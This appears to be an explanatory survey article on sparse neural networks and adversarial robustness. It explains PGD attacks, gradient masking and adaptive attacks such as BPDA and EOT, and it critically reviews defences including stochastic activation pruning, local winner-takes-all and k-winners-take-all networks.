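# Sparse Neural Networks, Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness

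## Sparse networks, adversarial attacks and how robustness is measured

An artificial neural network is a chain of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. In an ordinary, "dense" network, most weights and activations differ from zero, so nearly every unit influences every unit in the next layer, which makes it hard to trace why the network gave a particular answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, have therefore built sparse networks, in which most of the weights or most of the activations are exactly zero.

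Someone who knows how a neural network works can alter an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make the network misclassify it. There is no single answer to whether making a network sparse, so that people can understand it, also changes how well it withstands such attacks, because "sparse" names several different properties that need not have the same effect. Robustness is also hard to measure, since a network can look robust only because the attack used in the test worked badly.

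### What can be sparse

Activation sparsity means that most units output zero on any given input. For example, if a layer of six units has activations (0.1, 2.3, 0.4, 1.7, 0.2, 0.9) and keeps only the two largest, it outputs (0, 2.3, 0, 1.7, 0, 0). Another input would leave a different pair active. Units in dense language models, which predict the next word or word fragment of a text, typically respond to many unrelated things. Researchers hope that allowing only a few of many units to be active at once will push each unit to represent one thing.

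*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested this on a small language model trained on children's stories, with 8,192 units in each of five layers and only 8 of them active at a time. A second language model described a unit based on the texts that activated it most, then used only that description to guess which of twenty new texts would activate it. Its guesses were correct 86.6% of the time for the sparse model's units, where chance is 50%. They were correct 60.5% of the time for units in a dense model that predicted text equally well, and 66.7% for units in a dense model of the same width.

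Inactive units in a sparse network have to output exactly zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an earlier design that shrank the weaker activations without setting them to zero. The weak units still mixed unrelated features, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again.

Weight sparsity limits the connections between units. A unit that could have had a thousand incoming weights might keep only three, so a researcher can explain it by tracing three connections. Those connections are fixed, though the unit may well be active on every input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the standard architecture of language models, on Python code. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the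 smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could perform a simple task. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models of similar predictive quality. The circuit that decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark has 9 connections. At a fixed model size, though, sparser weights made the models less capable. The models also had mild activation sparsity, with one activation in four nonzero, so the results don't isolate the effect of weight sparsity.

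Sparse attention changes the attention step of a transformer, in which each token (a word or word fragment) gathers information from other tokens. The network computes the proportions afresh for each text. In "the cat that chased the mice was tired", the token "was" might draw 70% from "cat", 20% from "mice" and a little from each of the others. The usual formula, softmax, never gives exactly zero, so some information can flow along every link between tokens. Sparse attention cuts most links completely, perhaps leaving only the one to "cat", so a reader can see where the information came from. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained two existing language models until only 0.22% and 0.44% of their attention links remained, with almost no loss in predictive quality. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to 100 times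 fewer links. Many other sparse-attention designs aim only to save computation, often with fixed patterns chosen by hand, which reveal little about what the model has learned.

A fourth use of "sparse" describes the attack. In the attack literature, for instance in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a sparse attack changes only a few pixels, and the network it targets can have any density.

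### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. Researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as a slight change and what kind of attacker to assume. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask everyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model: the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong answer or a particular one. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Serious evaluations assume a white-box attacker because, as in cryptography, a defence is poor if it depends on nobody learning how it works.

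The attacker's capability usually takes the form of a perturbation limit, written $\varepsilon$. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the most common limit is

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i|x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon,$$

which says that no single pixel value may move by more than $\varepsilon$. Computers store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the customary $\varepsilon=8/255$ (about 0.031) allows a shift of eight levels. Researchers use it mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An $\ell_2$ limit instead bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, so that the attacker may spend much of it on a few pixels, and an $\ell_0$ limit bounds the number of changed pixels. Robustness figures under different limits do not compare. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not respect such limits. Their defence of the practice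 is that a network which fails even this tidy test will almost certainly fail in messier conditions.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and limit. With $n$ test inputs and a set $A$ of attacks,

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf 1\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big],$$

where $f$ is the network, $y_i$ the correct label of $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum means that an input counts as safe only if every attack in the set failed on it. This number is an upper bound on true robustness. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, whereas a failed attack may only have missed one, so a better attack can push the figure down but never up. For language models, where the attacker often changes words and not pixel values, researchers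 more often report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted output.

### Projected gradient descent

Trying every permitted image is out of the question, so attackers use calculus. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

$$x_{t+1}=\Pi_B\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y))\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ is the network's weights, which the attacker does not change. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose a little. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Each step is meant to increase the loss, although the method is called projected gradient descent.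 $B$ is the set of images within $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the projection $\Pi_B$ moves any image outside $B$ to the nearest point inside it. Under the per-pixel limit, this means clipping each pixel to its allowed range. With a limit of eight levels and a step of two, a pixel at 100 whose gradient stays positive moves to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stops.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also turned the attack into a defence, adversarial training, which chooses the weights by solving

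$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the worst permitted change $\delta$. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy under strong white-box attack. Attacks soon reduced the accuracy of most rival defences to nearly zero.

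Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that if each attack takes $T$ steps, adversarial training requires at least $T+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training. It also tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images, so evaluations report this clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy. For example, *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports clean accuracy and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and shows the usual trade-off between them. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust classification takes a considerably larger network than ordinary classification, which gives some reason to worry about the robustness of networks that lack most of their weights.

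### Gradient masking

PGD relies on the gradient to find adversarial examples, so it can fail when the gradient is uninformative. For example, if a layer rounds its inputs to whole numbers, a tiny change in the input almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and PGD makes no progress. But a slightly larger change, well within the limit, may push a value to the next whole number and change the network's answer. Gradient masking is this failure of gradient attacks when adversarial examples still exist.

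Sparse networks may appear robust only because their gradients are of little use to an attacker. A rule that keeps only the largest activations switches units on and off abruptly, and a gradient computed on one side of a switch gives no information about the other side. The k-winners-take-all networks used this effect on purpose, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) removed almost all of their apparent robustness.

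Many defences published at the time relied on gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Masking can also occur unintentionally. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers trained on voting data, some networks were so confident that limited numerical precision turned their gradients into zeros.

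Several symptoms give masking, or a badly run attack, away:

- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack takes more steps. The attack had not finished, and the earlier figure was too high. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that nothing changes. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point to published evaluations that had stopped PGD after 7 or 10 steps.
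- A black-box attack beats a white-box one. The white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more, so this should not happen. One defence recoded each pixel as a string of ones and zeros, and its inventors reported 80% accuracy against their white-box attack. Adversarial examples that they had made on a different network and simply carried over brought it down to 67%.
- Huge perturbations fail to bring accuracy to zero. At a limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can then do better than guess. Tramèr and colleagues describe a defence that seemed to retain some accuracy on handwritten digits even at that limit, which said more about the attack than about the defence.

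Passing all these checks proves little. Pintor and colleagues stress that the checks detect known faults and cannot rule out a better attack. They found a mundane fault in the four most widely used attack libraries, where the PGD code returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one had already fooled the network.

### Repairing the attack

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to attack networks with a layer that blocks the gradient. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, from input to answer, and a backward pass, which works out layer by layer how the answer depends on the input. If layer $f^i$ blocks the gradient, the attacker finds a smooth function $g$ with $g(x)\approx f^i(x)$, runs the forward pass with the real $f^i$, and uses the derivative of $g$ only in the backward pass. If the layer compresses and restores an image,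 its output looks much like its input, so the attacker can use $g(x)=x$. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. Using $g$ in both passes works far worse or not at all, because the attacker is then attacking a different network. Against the recoded pixels, BPDA cut the reported 80% to 30%, below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training without recoding.

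Randomness calls for another repair. If a defence makes a random choice $r$ each time it runs, a gradient from one run may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages over many runs:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\nabla_x L_{r_1}(\theta,x,y)+\dots+\nabla_x L_{r_n}(\theta,x,y)\Big).$$

Here $L_{r_1}$ is the loss when the defence makes the random choice $r_1$, and so on. The attacker draws $n$ random choices, computes a gradient for each and follows the mean $\bar g$, which points towards changes that work whatever the defence draws. One defence randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, and its inventors had dismissed an attack over all possible choices as computationally impossible. With EOT, Athalye and colleagues reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Averaging the gradient over small random changes to the input similarly helps against networks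 that have jagged gradients but no randomness.

A third option is to attack without gradients, for example by trying random changes and keeping those that raise the loss. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calls adding such an attack to the test suite the standard remedy for masking. But no fixed suite is enough. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had already been tested with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The tools for breaking them were all well known, but the earlier testers had lacked the patience to work out how each defence was stopping the attack.

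### Other things called robustness

Papers on sparse networks often report robustness to random noise, to image corruptions such as blur or poor contrast, or to wrong labels in the training data, none of which is adversarial robustness. Noise and corruption arise without regard to the network, so testing with them measures average behaviour. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it. Robustness to wrong labels is even less like adversarial robustness, since the errors are in the training data and nobody tampers with the test inputs.

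Adversarial changes to an image can raise the loss much more than random changes of the same size. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each pixel value's gradient times its change. If an attacker changes every value by $\varepsilon$ and picks every sign correctly, the loss rises by about $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel value $i$. With random signs, most terms cancel, and the typical effect is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. If $m$ of the gradient entries have equal size and the rest are zero, the attacker's effect is larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this factor can reach about 55. It falls to 10 if only 100 entries are nonzero.

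This is one way sparsity could matter, since a gradient with few nonzero entries leaves an attacker fewer input changes to coordinate. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) uses this argument to explain why certain spiking networks, whose units communicate in discrete pulses, resist attack without any added defence. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* reports the reverse connection, that stronger adversarial training produces sparser gradients. But the ratio only compares two kinds of damage and doesn't limit how large either can be. Gradient masking can also produce many zeros, so the spiking-network experiments check the gradients' size.

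### Three possible verdicts

Suppose a sparse network and a dense one are equally accurate on unaltered images, but the sparse one has higher robust accuracy. If sparsity really supports robustness, this advantage should survive attacks designed for the sparse network, including attacks that don't use gradients. A mathematical proof that no permitted change to an input alters the network's answer would be stronger evidence, but such proofs are seldom practical for large networks and cover only the inputs examined.

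Sparsity may instead make a network less robust. This is easier to show than a benefit, because each successful attack is direct evidence of a vulnerability. But the comparison with a dense network is fair only if a weak attack hasn't inflated the dense network's robustness score.

The support may also be only apparent and vanish once someone repairs the attack. A table of results can look the same in either case. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that a network with 80% of its weights removed outperformed its dense original at nearly every attack strength on two image datasets, and suggests that pruning had removed weights that attackers exploit. That may be true, but the attacks were gradient-based, and both real support and masked gradients would produce an advantage against such attacks.

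## Randomly selected activations: stochastic activation pruning and competing units

A network can make its activations sparse by randomly selecting, each time it classifies an image, which units stay active and which output zero. Even an attacker who knows every weight cannot know which units will be active when the network classifies the altered image. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), introduced in 2018, works this way, but researchers have since reduced its robust accuracy to almost zero. A later design, the stochastic local winner-takes-all network, has some of the highest robust accuracies reported on CIFAR-10, but no outside group appears to have published an attack on it.

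### How stochastic activation pruning works

In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) treated defence as a zero-sum game in which the attacker picks a perturbation and the defender picks a network. The best strategy in such games is generally to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors, where any fixed choice loses to an opponent who knows it. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) adds this randomness to a trained network without further training.

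Suppose a layer has $a$ units with activations $h_1,\dots,h_a$. SAP turns their sizes into probabilities,

$$p_j=\frac{|h_j|}{|h_1|+\dots+|h_a|},$$

and then draws a unit $r$ times with these probabilities. The same unit can come up more than once. Units that come up at least once stay active, and the rest output zero. A unit misses a single draw with probability $1-p_j$ and misses all of them with probability $(1-p_j)^r$, so its chance of staying active, the retention probability, is

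$$q_j=1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

SAP divides each surviving activation by its survival probability $q_j$. An activation that survives half the time is therefore doubled when it survives, and its average over many passes is still $h_j$.

Take a layer of four units with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four draws, which happen to pick A, B, A and D:

| Unit | Activation | Chance per draw | Retention probability | Value if kept | Output in this pass |
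|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.4 | 0.87 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| B | 3 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 3.39 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 2.91 | 2.91 |

C drops out although it is stronger than D, and D's activation nearly triples. The next pass on the same image may well keep C and drop D. On average, 2.6 of the four units stay active.

SAP repeats this in every layer, runs the image through the network several times and averages the outputs. If the network were linear, that average would approach the output of the unpruned network. Dhillon and colleagues found that it comes close in real networks too, which is why SAP loses little accuracy. This similarity is also a reason to doubt the defence, because the unpruned network has almost no robustness.

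The number of draws sets the sparsity. Nearly every unit survives when there are very many draws, and the network loses accuracy when there are few. In the main experiments, the number of draws equaled the number of units in the layer. In a wide layer with equal activations, that leaves about 63% of the units active, so SAP is much less sparse than networks built for interpretability.

### The first robustness figures

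The test network classified 89.8% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly without SAP and 83.3% with it. Dhillon and colleagues then attacked both versions with repeated gradient steps, allowing each colour value to move by at most 4 of 255 levels. The unpruned network's accuracy fell to 31.0%. With SAP, it fell only to 76.7%, although the attacker averaged ten gradients at every step to smooth out the randomness.

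They also made adversarial examples on the unpruned network and showed them to the SAP network, whose accuracy then fell to 50.8%. This attack, made without accounting for the defence, did far better than one aimed at it, which is a symptom of gradient masking. They attributed the difference to the attack on SAP being noisier and requiring more computation. They estimated that averaging 1,000 gradients for 512 images would take about six hours on eight graphics processors. But slowing the attacker's computation does not remove any adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues object to counting such a delay as robustness.

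Comparisons with other modifications support the same conclusion. Adding random noise to the weights or activations gave no robustness, and neither did dropout, which switches off units with equal probability regardless of their activation. Permanently removing the smallest weights didn't help either, which Dhillon and colleagues attributed to the attacker being able to compute the smaller network's gradient. They left open why SAP succeeded where other random methods failed. But if a sparse network gives no protection once its gradient is available, SAP's advantage probably came from spoiling the gradient.

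They also reported that SAP raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network by nearly 8 percentage points at perturbations of 16 and 32 levels. That comparison used single-step attacks, so it is weak evidence that SAP helps.

### Two attacks and an erratum

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP and other defences in 2018. They criticised the original evaluation for taking only one gradient step, although the March 2018 version of the SAP paper does contain the multi-step attack above. Their attack used EOT, averaging ten gradients at each step of PGD. They also had to fix a numerical fault that made some gradients explode, which arose because SAP divides by the retention probability, and this is close to zero for very weak units.

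SAP's accuracy fell to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031, the usual limit of eight pixel levels. Because the network is random, a single misclassification might be due to chance, so they also used a stricter rule that counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten. Under this rule, accuracy at 0.031 was still below 10%.

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that these figures came from a weakened copy of the defence. The copy used a single forward pass, whereas SAP averages several, and compensated by drawing twice as many times as the layer had units. In the four-unit example, eight draws would keep 3.3 units active on average instead of 2.6, so the layer would behave more like an ordinary one and its gradients would be less noisy.

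The 2018 attack no longer worked against a correct version of SAP. Even when it aimed at a particular wrong class, it succeeded less than half the time. Adversarial examples transferred from the unpruned network worked better, succeeding 70% of the time, as the tables in the original SAP paper suggested they would.

Dhillon and Carlini then changed the attack to run the real, random SAP network in the forward pass but compute the gradient through the unpruned network, an application of BPDA. This attack reduced SAP's accuracy to 0.1%.

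A gradient from a different network beats an average of gradients from the right one partly because of noise, since ten samples are few when every layer makes many random choices. Another reason is that averaging recovers the true gradient only if the probabilities of those choices don't depend on the image. In SAP they do, because a change to the image that strengthens a unit also makes that unit more likely to survive. A gradient computed with the random draws held fixed leaves out this effect.

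The effect can be large. If D's activation rises from 1 to 1.1, its average output rises by 0.1. With the draws held fixed, the value D passes on when it survives rises only from 2.91 to 2.98, and D survives about a third of the time, so the averaged gradient is roughly a quarter of its true value. Averaging over more samples would not correct this. The unpruned layer passes on the full 0.1 without noise, and since its activation equals SAP's average output, it is a natural replacement for SAP in the backward pass.

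This episode shows that published attacks need checking as well as defences. For two years, the standard evidence against SAP was an experiment on a slightly different defence. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* documents another error, in an attack published in 2024 whose code allowed perturbations of up to 160/255 despite a stated limit of 8/255. Once the attack respected the limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. The first things to check are whether the attacker's copy of the defence reaches its reported clean accuracy when run as prescribed, and whether the altered images stay within the limit.

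Despite the error, a single working attack was enough to refute the claim about SAP. Of the three verdicts, "apparent support" clearly fits SAP.

### Blocks of competing units

Stochastic local winner-takes-all (LWTA) networks also choose active units at random, but they use the random layers from the start of training. Alexos, Panousis and Chatzis (2020) proposed them as a defence in *Local Competition and Uncertainty for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*. The idea comes from neuroscience research suggesting that neurons with similar functions form groups in which one active neuron silences the others.

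An LWTA layer divides its units into blocks of $U$ units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, $h_u$, with no further nonlinearity. The block then selects one unit, called the winner, which passes on its sum while the others output zero. In older versions the unit with the largest sum always won. The stochastic version draws the winner with probabilities

$$\pi_u=\frac{e^{h_u}}{e^{h_1}+\dots+e^{h_U}}.$$

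If a block of two units has sums of 2 and 1, it outputs (2, 0) with probability 73% and (0, 1) with probability 27%. Exactly one unit per block is active, so blocks of two leave 50% of a layer active and blocks of sixteen leave about 6%. Unlike SAP, the layer doesn't rescale the active unit's output. In networks that process images with sliding filters, the later versions randomly select the active unit separately at each position in the image.

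Training has to cope with the random choices. The designers use variational inference, a method for learning probability distributions by optimisation, and minimise

$$\sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(y_i,f(x_i;\hat\xi)\big)+\sum_b \mathrm{KL}\big[q(\xi_b)\,\|\,p(\xi_b)\big].$$

The first sum is the ordinary classification loss, computed with one sampled set of winners $\hat\xi$. In the second, $q(\xi_b)$ is the distribution of the winner in block $b$, and $p(\xi_b)$ gives every unit the same chance, $1/U$. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are. It is zero when all units are equally likely to win and reaches $\ln U$ when one unit always wins, so including it in the loss favors a more random choice of winner.

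A hard choice of winner has no useful gradient, so during training the network replaces it with a soft one:

$$\tilde\xi_u=\operatorname{softmax}\big((\log\pi_u+g_u)/\tau\big).$$

The $g_u$ are random numbers, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the weights come to selecting a single unit. At a low temperature, one unit gets nearly all the weight, but the weights still change smoothly with the input.

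### Sparsity or randomness?

Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning*, tested the idea more fully. They added a second random mechanism that learns which connections each layer needs and keeps or drops them by chance on each pass. At test time the network averaged its output over five passes. On CIFAR-10, under 200 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.031, a conventional network without adversarial training kept 7.0% accuracy, and the LWTA version, also without it, kept 81.4%. Adversarial training itself yields less than 50% at that limit, so it would be surprising if a change of activation function alone had achieved 81.4%.

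Their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, help to separate sparsity from randomness. They compared several versions of one network under PGD at a limit of 0.3, always with blocks of two:

| Version | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional units | 99.2% | 8.2% |
| Largest unit always wins | 99.3% | 30.2% |
| Largest unit always wins, random connections | 99.4% | 89.0% |
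| Random winner | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| Random winner, random connections | 99.2% | 93.5% |

Choosing the winner at random triples accuracy under attack, even though the activations stay exactly as sparse, with half the units active. Making the connections random instead has almost the same effect. Activation sparsity without randomness gave a modest gain here and in two other network designs, and in a fourth it lowered accuracy under PGD from 38.2% to 30.3%. Nearly all of the reported robustness therefore appeared when randomness was added, and randomness also makes gradients noisy. Sparser blocks didn't help either. On CIFAR-10, going from two units per block to four cut accuracy under PGD from 82.6% to 46.0%, mainly because accuracy on unaltered images fell to 51.0%. Panousis and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the network.

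They also plotted the network's score for each class during PGD. In the conventional network, the scores moved steadily towards a wrong answer. In the LWTA network, they jittered but barely changed. The designers concluded that the attacker could not exploit the gradient and counted this in the defence's favour, though it is close to a description of gradient masking. They do not report averaging gradients over the random choices, and they followed a test procedure that other researchers had designed for conventional networks.

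Some of the figures are also questionable. After training on single-step adversarial examples, the full CIFAR-10 network scored 83.0% on unaltered images and 87.0% under two of the attacks. An attacker can always submit the original image unchanged, so an effective attack should not raise accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the attacks were run on a smaller sample of images.

### The claim with adversarial training

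Later that year, Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) made the strongest claim in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, which combined LWTA layers with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Their largest network kept 84.3% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, against 55.8% for the same architecture with conventional units. Its accuracy on unaltered images was also higher, at 92.3% against 85.4%.

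They then used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. The LWTA network kept 82.6% accuracy, nearly 17 points above the next-best model in their comparison, which was trained on additional data. This time they addressed the randomness by repeating the suite's main gradient attack, an automatically tuned form of PGD, and averaging 20 gradients at each step. Accuracy was 82.55% with one loss function and 79.0% with another. They called the decrease negligible.

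So the attacks did average over the sampling, at least in this second evaluation. Whether they did so well enough is another matter, because the same combination has failed badly elsewhere. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, studied networks that randomly blur, rotate or otherwise transform an image before classifying it. They ran three attacks on each network:

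| Attack | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Imagenette, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with averaged gradients | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary attack with averaged gradients | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, a network appeared nearly invulnerable under AutoAttack with averaging, but the new attack could fool it almost every time. The new attack used a different loss function and a better optimiser, and its designers attribute its success to less variable gradients. LWTA networks are random in a different place, so their true accuracy may not fall as far. But 79% accuracy under AutoAttack with averaging is compatible with a much lower true accuracy.

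AutoAttack decides whether an altered image fools the network from a single evaluation, a weakness the developer Buntender points out in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the suite. If the network is random, that one wrong answer may be an accident. The suite can then settle on an image that the network classifies correctly on the next pass, even though further search would have found one that fools it reliably. Such accidents could easily occur with the LWTA networks, which used a single random pass for each prediction.

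Adversarial training doesn't settle the question either, because it can only protect a network against the attacks it trains on. If random winners spoil the gradients, the adversarial examples made during training are weak too. Sitawarin and colleagues ran into this problem when they added adversarial training to random transformations on Imagenette. Athalye and colleagues give the same explanation for the disappointing result of adversarial training with recoded pixels. Weak training attacks could also explain why the LWTA network avoided the usual loss of accuracy on unaltered images. It isn't clear from the published results whether this is the reason, or whether the network really became more accurate on both unaltered and adversarial images.

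### What an independent test would need

The figures have circulated without anyone checking them. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022), a review of sparse Bayesian methods, repeats them as evidence for LWTA networks but adds no new attack. *Adversarial Defense on CIFAR-10*, an archived leaderboard, ranks LWTA networks in the first three places, with the next entry at 59.7%, but it only compiles reported results.

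An attacker could adapt the attack that broke SAP by running the real network forward with random winners and computing the gradient through a smooth layer in which every unit outputs its average, $\pi_u h_u$. Averaging gradients with the winners held fixed would miss part of the change in output, because changing the image also changes which units are likely to win. In the block with sums of 2 and 1, raising the first sum by 0.1 raises that unit's average output by 0.113, but the averaged gradient with fixed winners gives an increase of only 0.073. The soft winners that the designers use in training would also work, since they let the gradient pass through the choice of winner. Panousis and colleagues do not state whether the gradients in their attacks included the image's effect on that choice.

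A tester should try several such replacements, since a poor one can make a defence look strong. Sitawarin and colleagues found this with an earlier random-transformation defence. Its inventors had obtained gradients from small neural networks trained to imitate the transformations, and attacks using these networks left the defence's accuracy at 52.3%. Pretending the transformations did nothing cut it to 36.5%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed cut it to 25.2%.

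Another useful experiment would be to switch off the randomness by keeping the same weights and always letting the largest unit win. The network would then be as sparse as before but no longer random. If it stays robust under attack, sparsity deserves some of the credit. If it doesn't, adversarial examples made on it may also fool the random version, as they did with SAP. A tester should also use many more than 20 gradients per step, increase the number until accuracy stops falling, and classify each final image many times. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) found that networks with internal random noise withstood ordinary PGD better than networks without it, but were less robust than those networks once the attacker averaged the gradients.

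Finally, the tester can check the attack itself. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes altering the defended network so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then seeing whether the attack finds it. In eleven of thirteen flawed evaluations, the original attack would have failed this check. The other two passed, and four improved attacks that had greatly reduced the measured robustness still failed the check. Passing therefore doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, but if an attack on LWTA networks failed the check, its results would not be reliable evidence of their robustness.

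### Competing units as a tool for interpretability

Panousis and Chatzis (2023) used the same layers for interpretability in *DISCOVER*. They trained vision transformers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with stochastic LWTA blocks instead of the usual activation function. In the last such layer of the smallest model, an average image activated 98% of the 768 units when they were conventional, and exactly 48 when they were grouped into blocks of sixteen. Accuracy fell from 72.2% with conventional units to 71.1% with blocks of sixteen and 70.5% with blocks of 24, which leave about 4% of the units active.

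They described each unit by recording its activation on many images and using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to score how well each phrase in a long list fits each image. They then gave the unit the phrase whose scores best matched its activations. With a list of 20,000 common English words, the similarity between the descriptions and the names of the image classes rose from 0.613 for conventional units to 0.646 for blocks of sixteen. In the final layer, where each unit has a known label, the method named 78.3% of the units correctly, compared with 78.0% in the conventional network.

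These gains are small. The clearer benefit is that a person has only 48 units to look through. For a photograph of a white dog, the most active conventional units had descriptions such as "red/orange beak & legs". In the LWTA network with blocks of sixteen, most of the top descriptions fitted a white, fluffy animal, though one was "egret". With blocks of eight, the top descriptions included "a cucumber plant". Since the winners are random, another pass over the same photograph may activate different units, so a list of active units from one pass may not apply to the next.

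Panousis and Chatzis mention the earlier robustness results as an advantage of LWTA layers, but they did not test these models against attacks. These models are much sparser than the two-unit networks in the earlier experiments and had no adversarial training.

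## k-winners-take-all networks

A k-winners-take-all layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) proposed using these layers as a defence in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*. The same image always activates the same units, but a tiny change to the image can abruptly activate different ones, which makes the gradient nearly useless to an attacker. Xiao and colleagues masked the gradient deliberately, whereas many earlier defences had done so by accident. They reported higher robust accuracy both with and without adversarial training, but Tramèr and colleagues (2020) reduced the accuracy of networks trained either way to almost zero.

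### The activation function

A k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) layer with $N$ values $y_1,\dots,y_N$ outputs

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is one of the } k \text{ largest values,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Layers differ in size, so Xiao and colleagues fix a sparsity ratio $\gamma$ for the whole network and set $k=\lfloor\gamma N\rfloor$ in a layer of $N$ units. In convolutional layers, the outputs of all filters at all positions compete with one another. At $\gamma=0.1$, a layer with 64 filters and 32 × 32 positions keeps 6,553 of its 65,536 values active. Competition is more local in the LWTA layers of the previous section, where each small block has its own winner.

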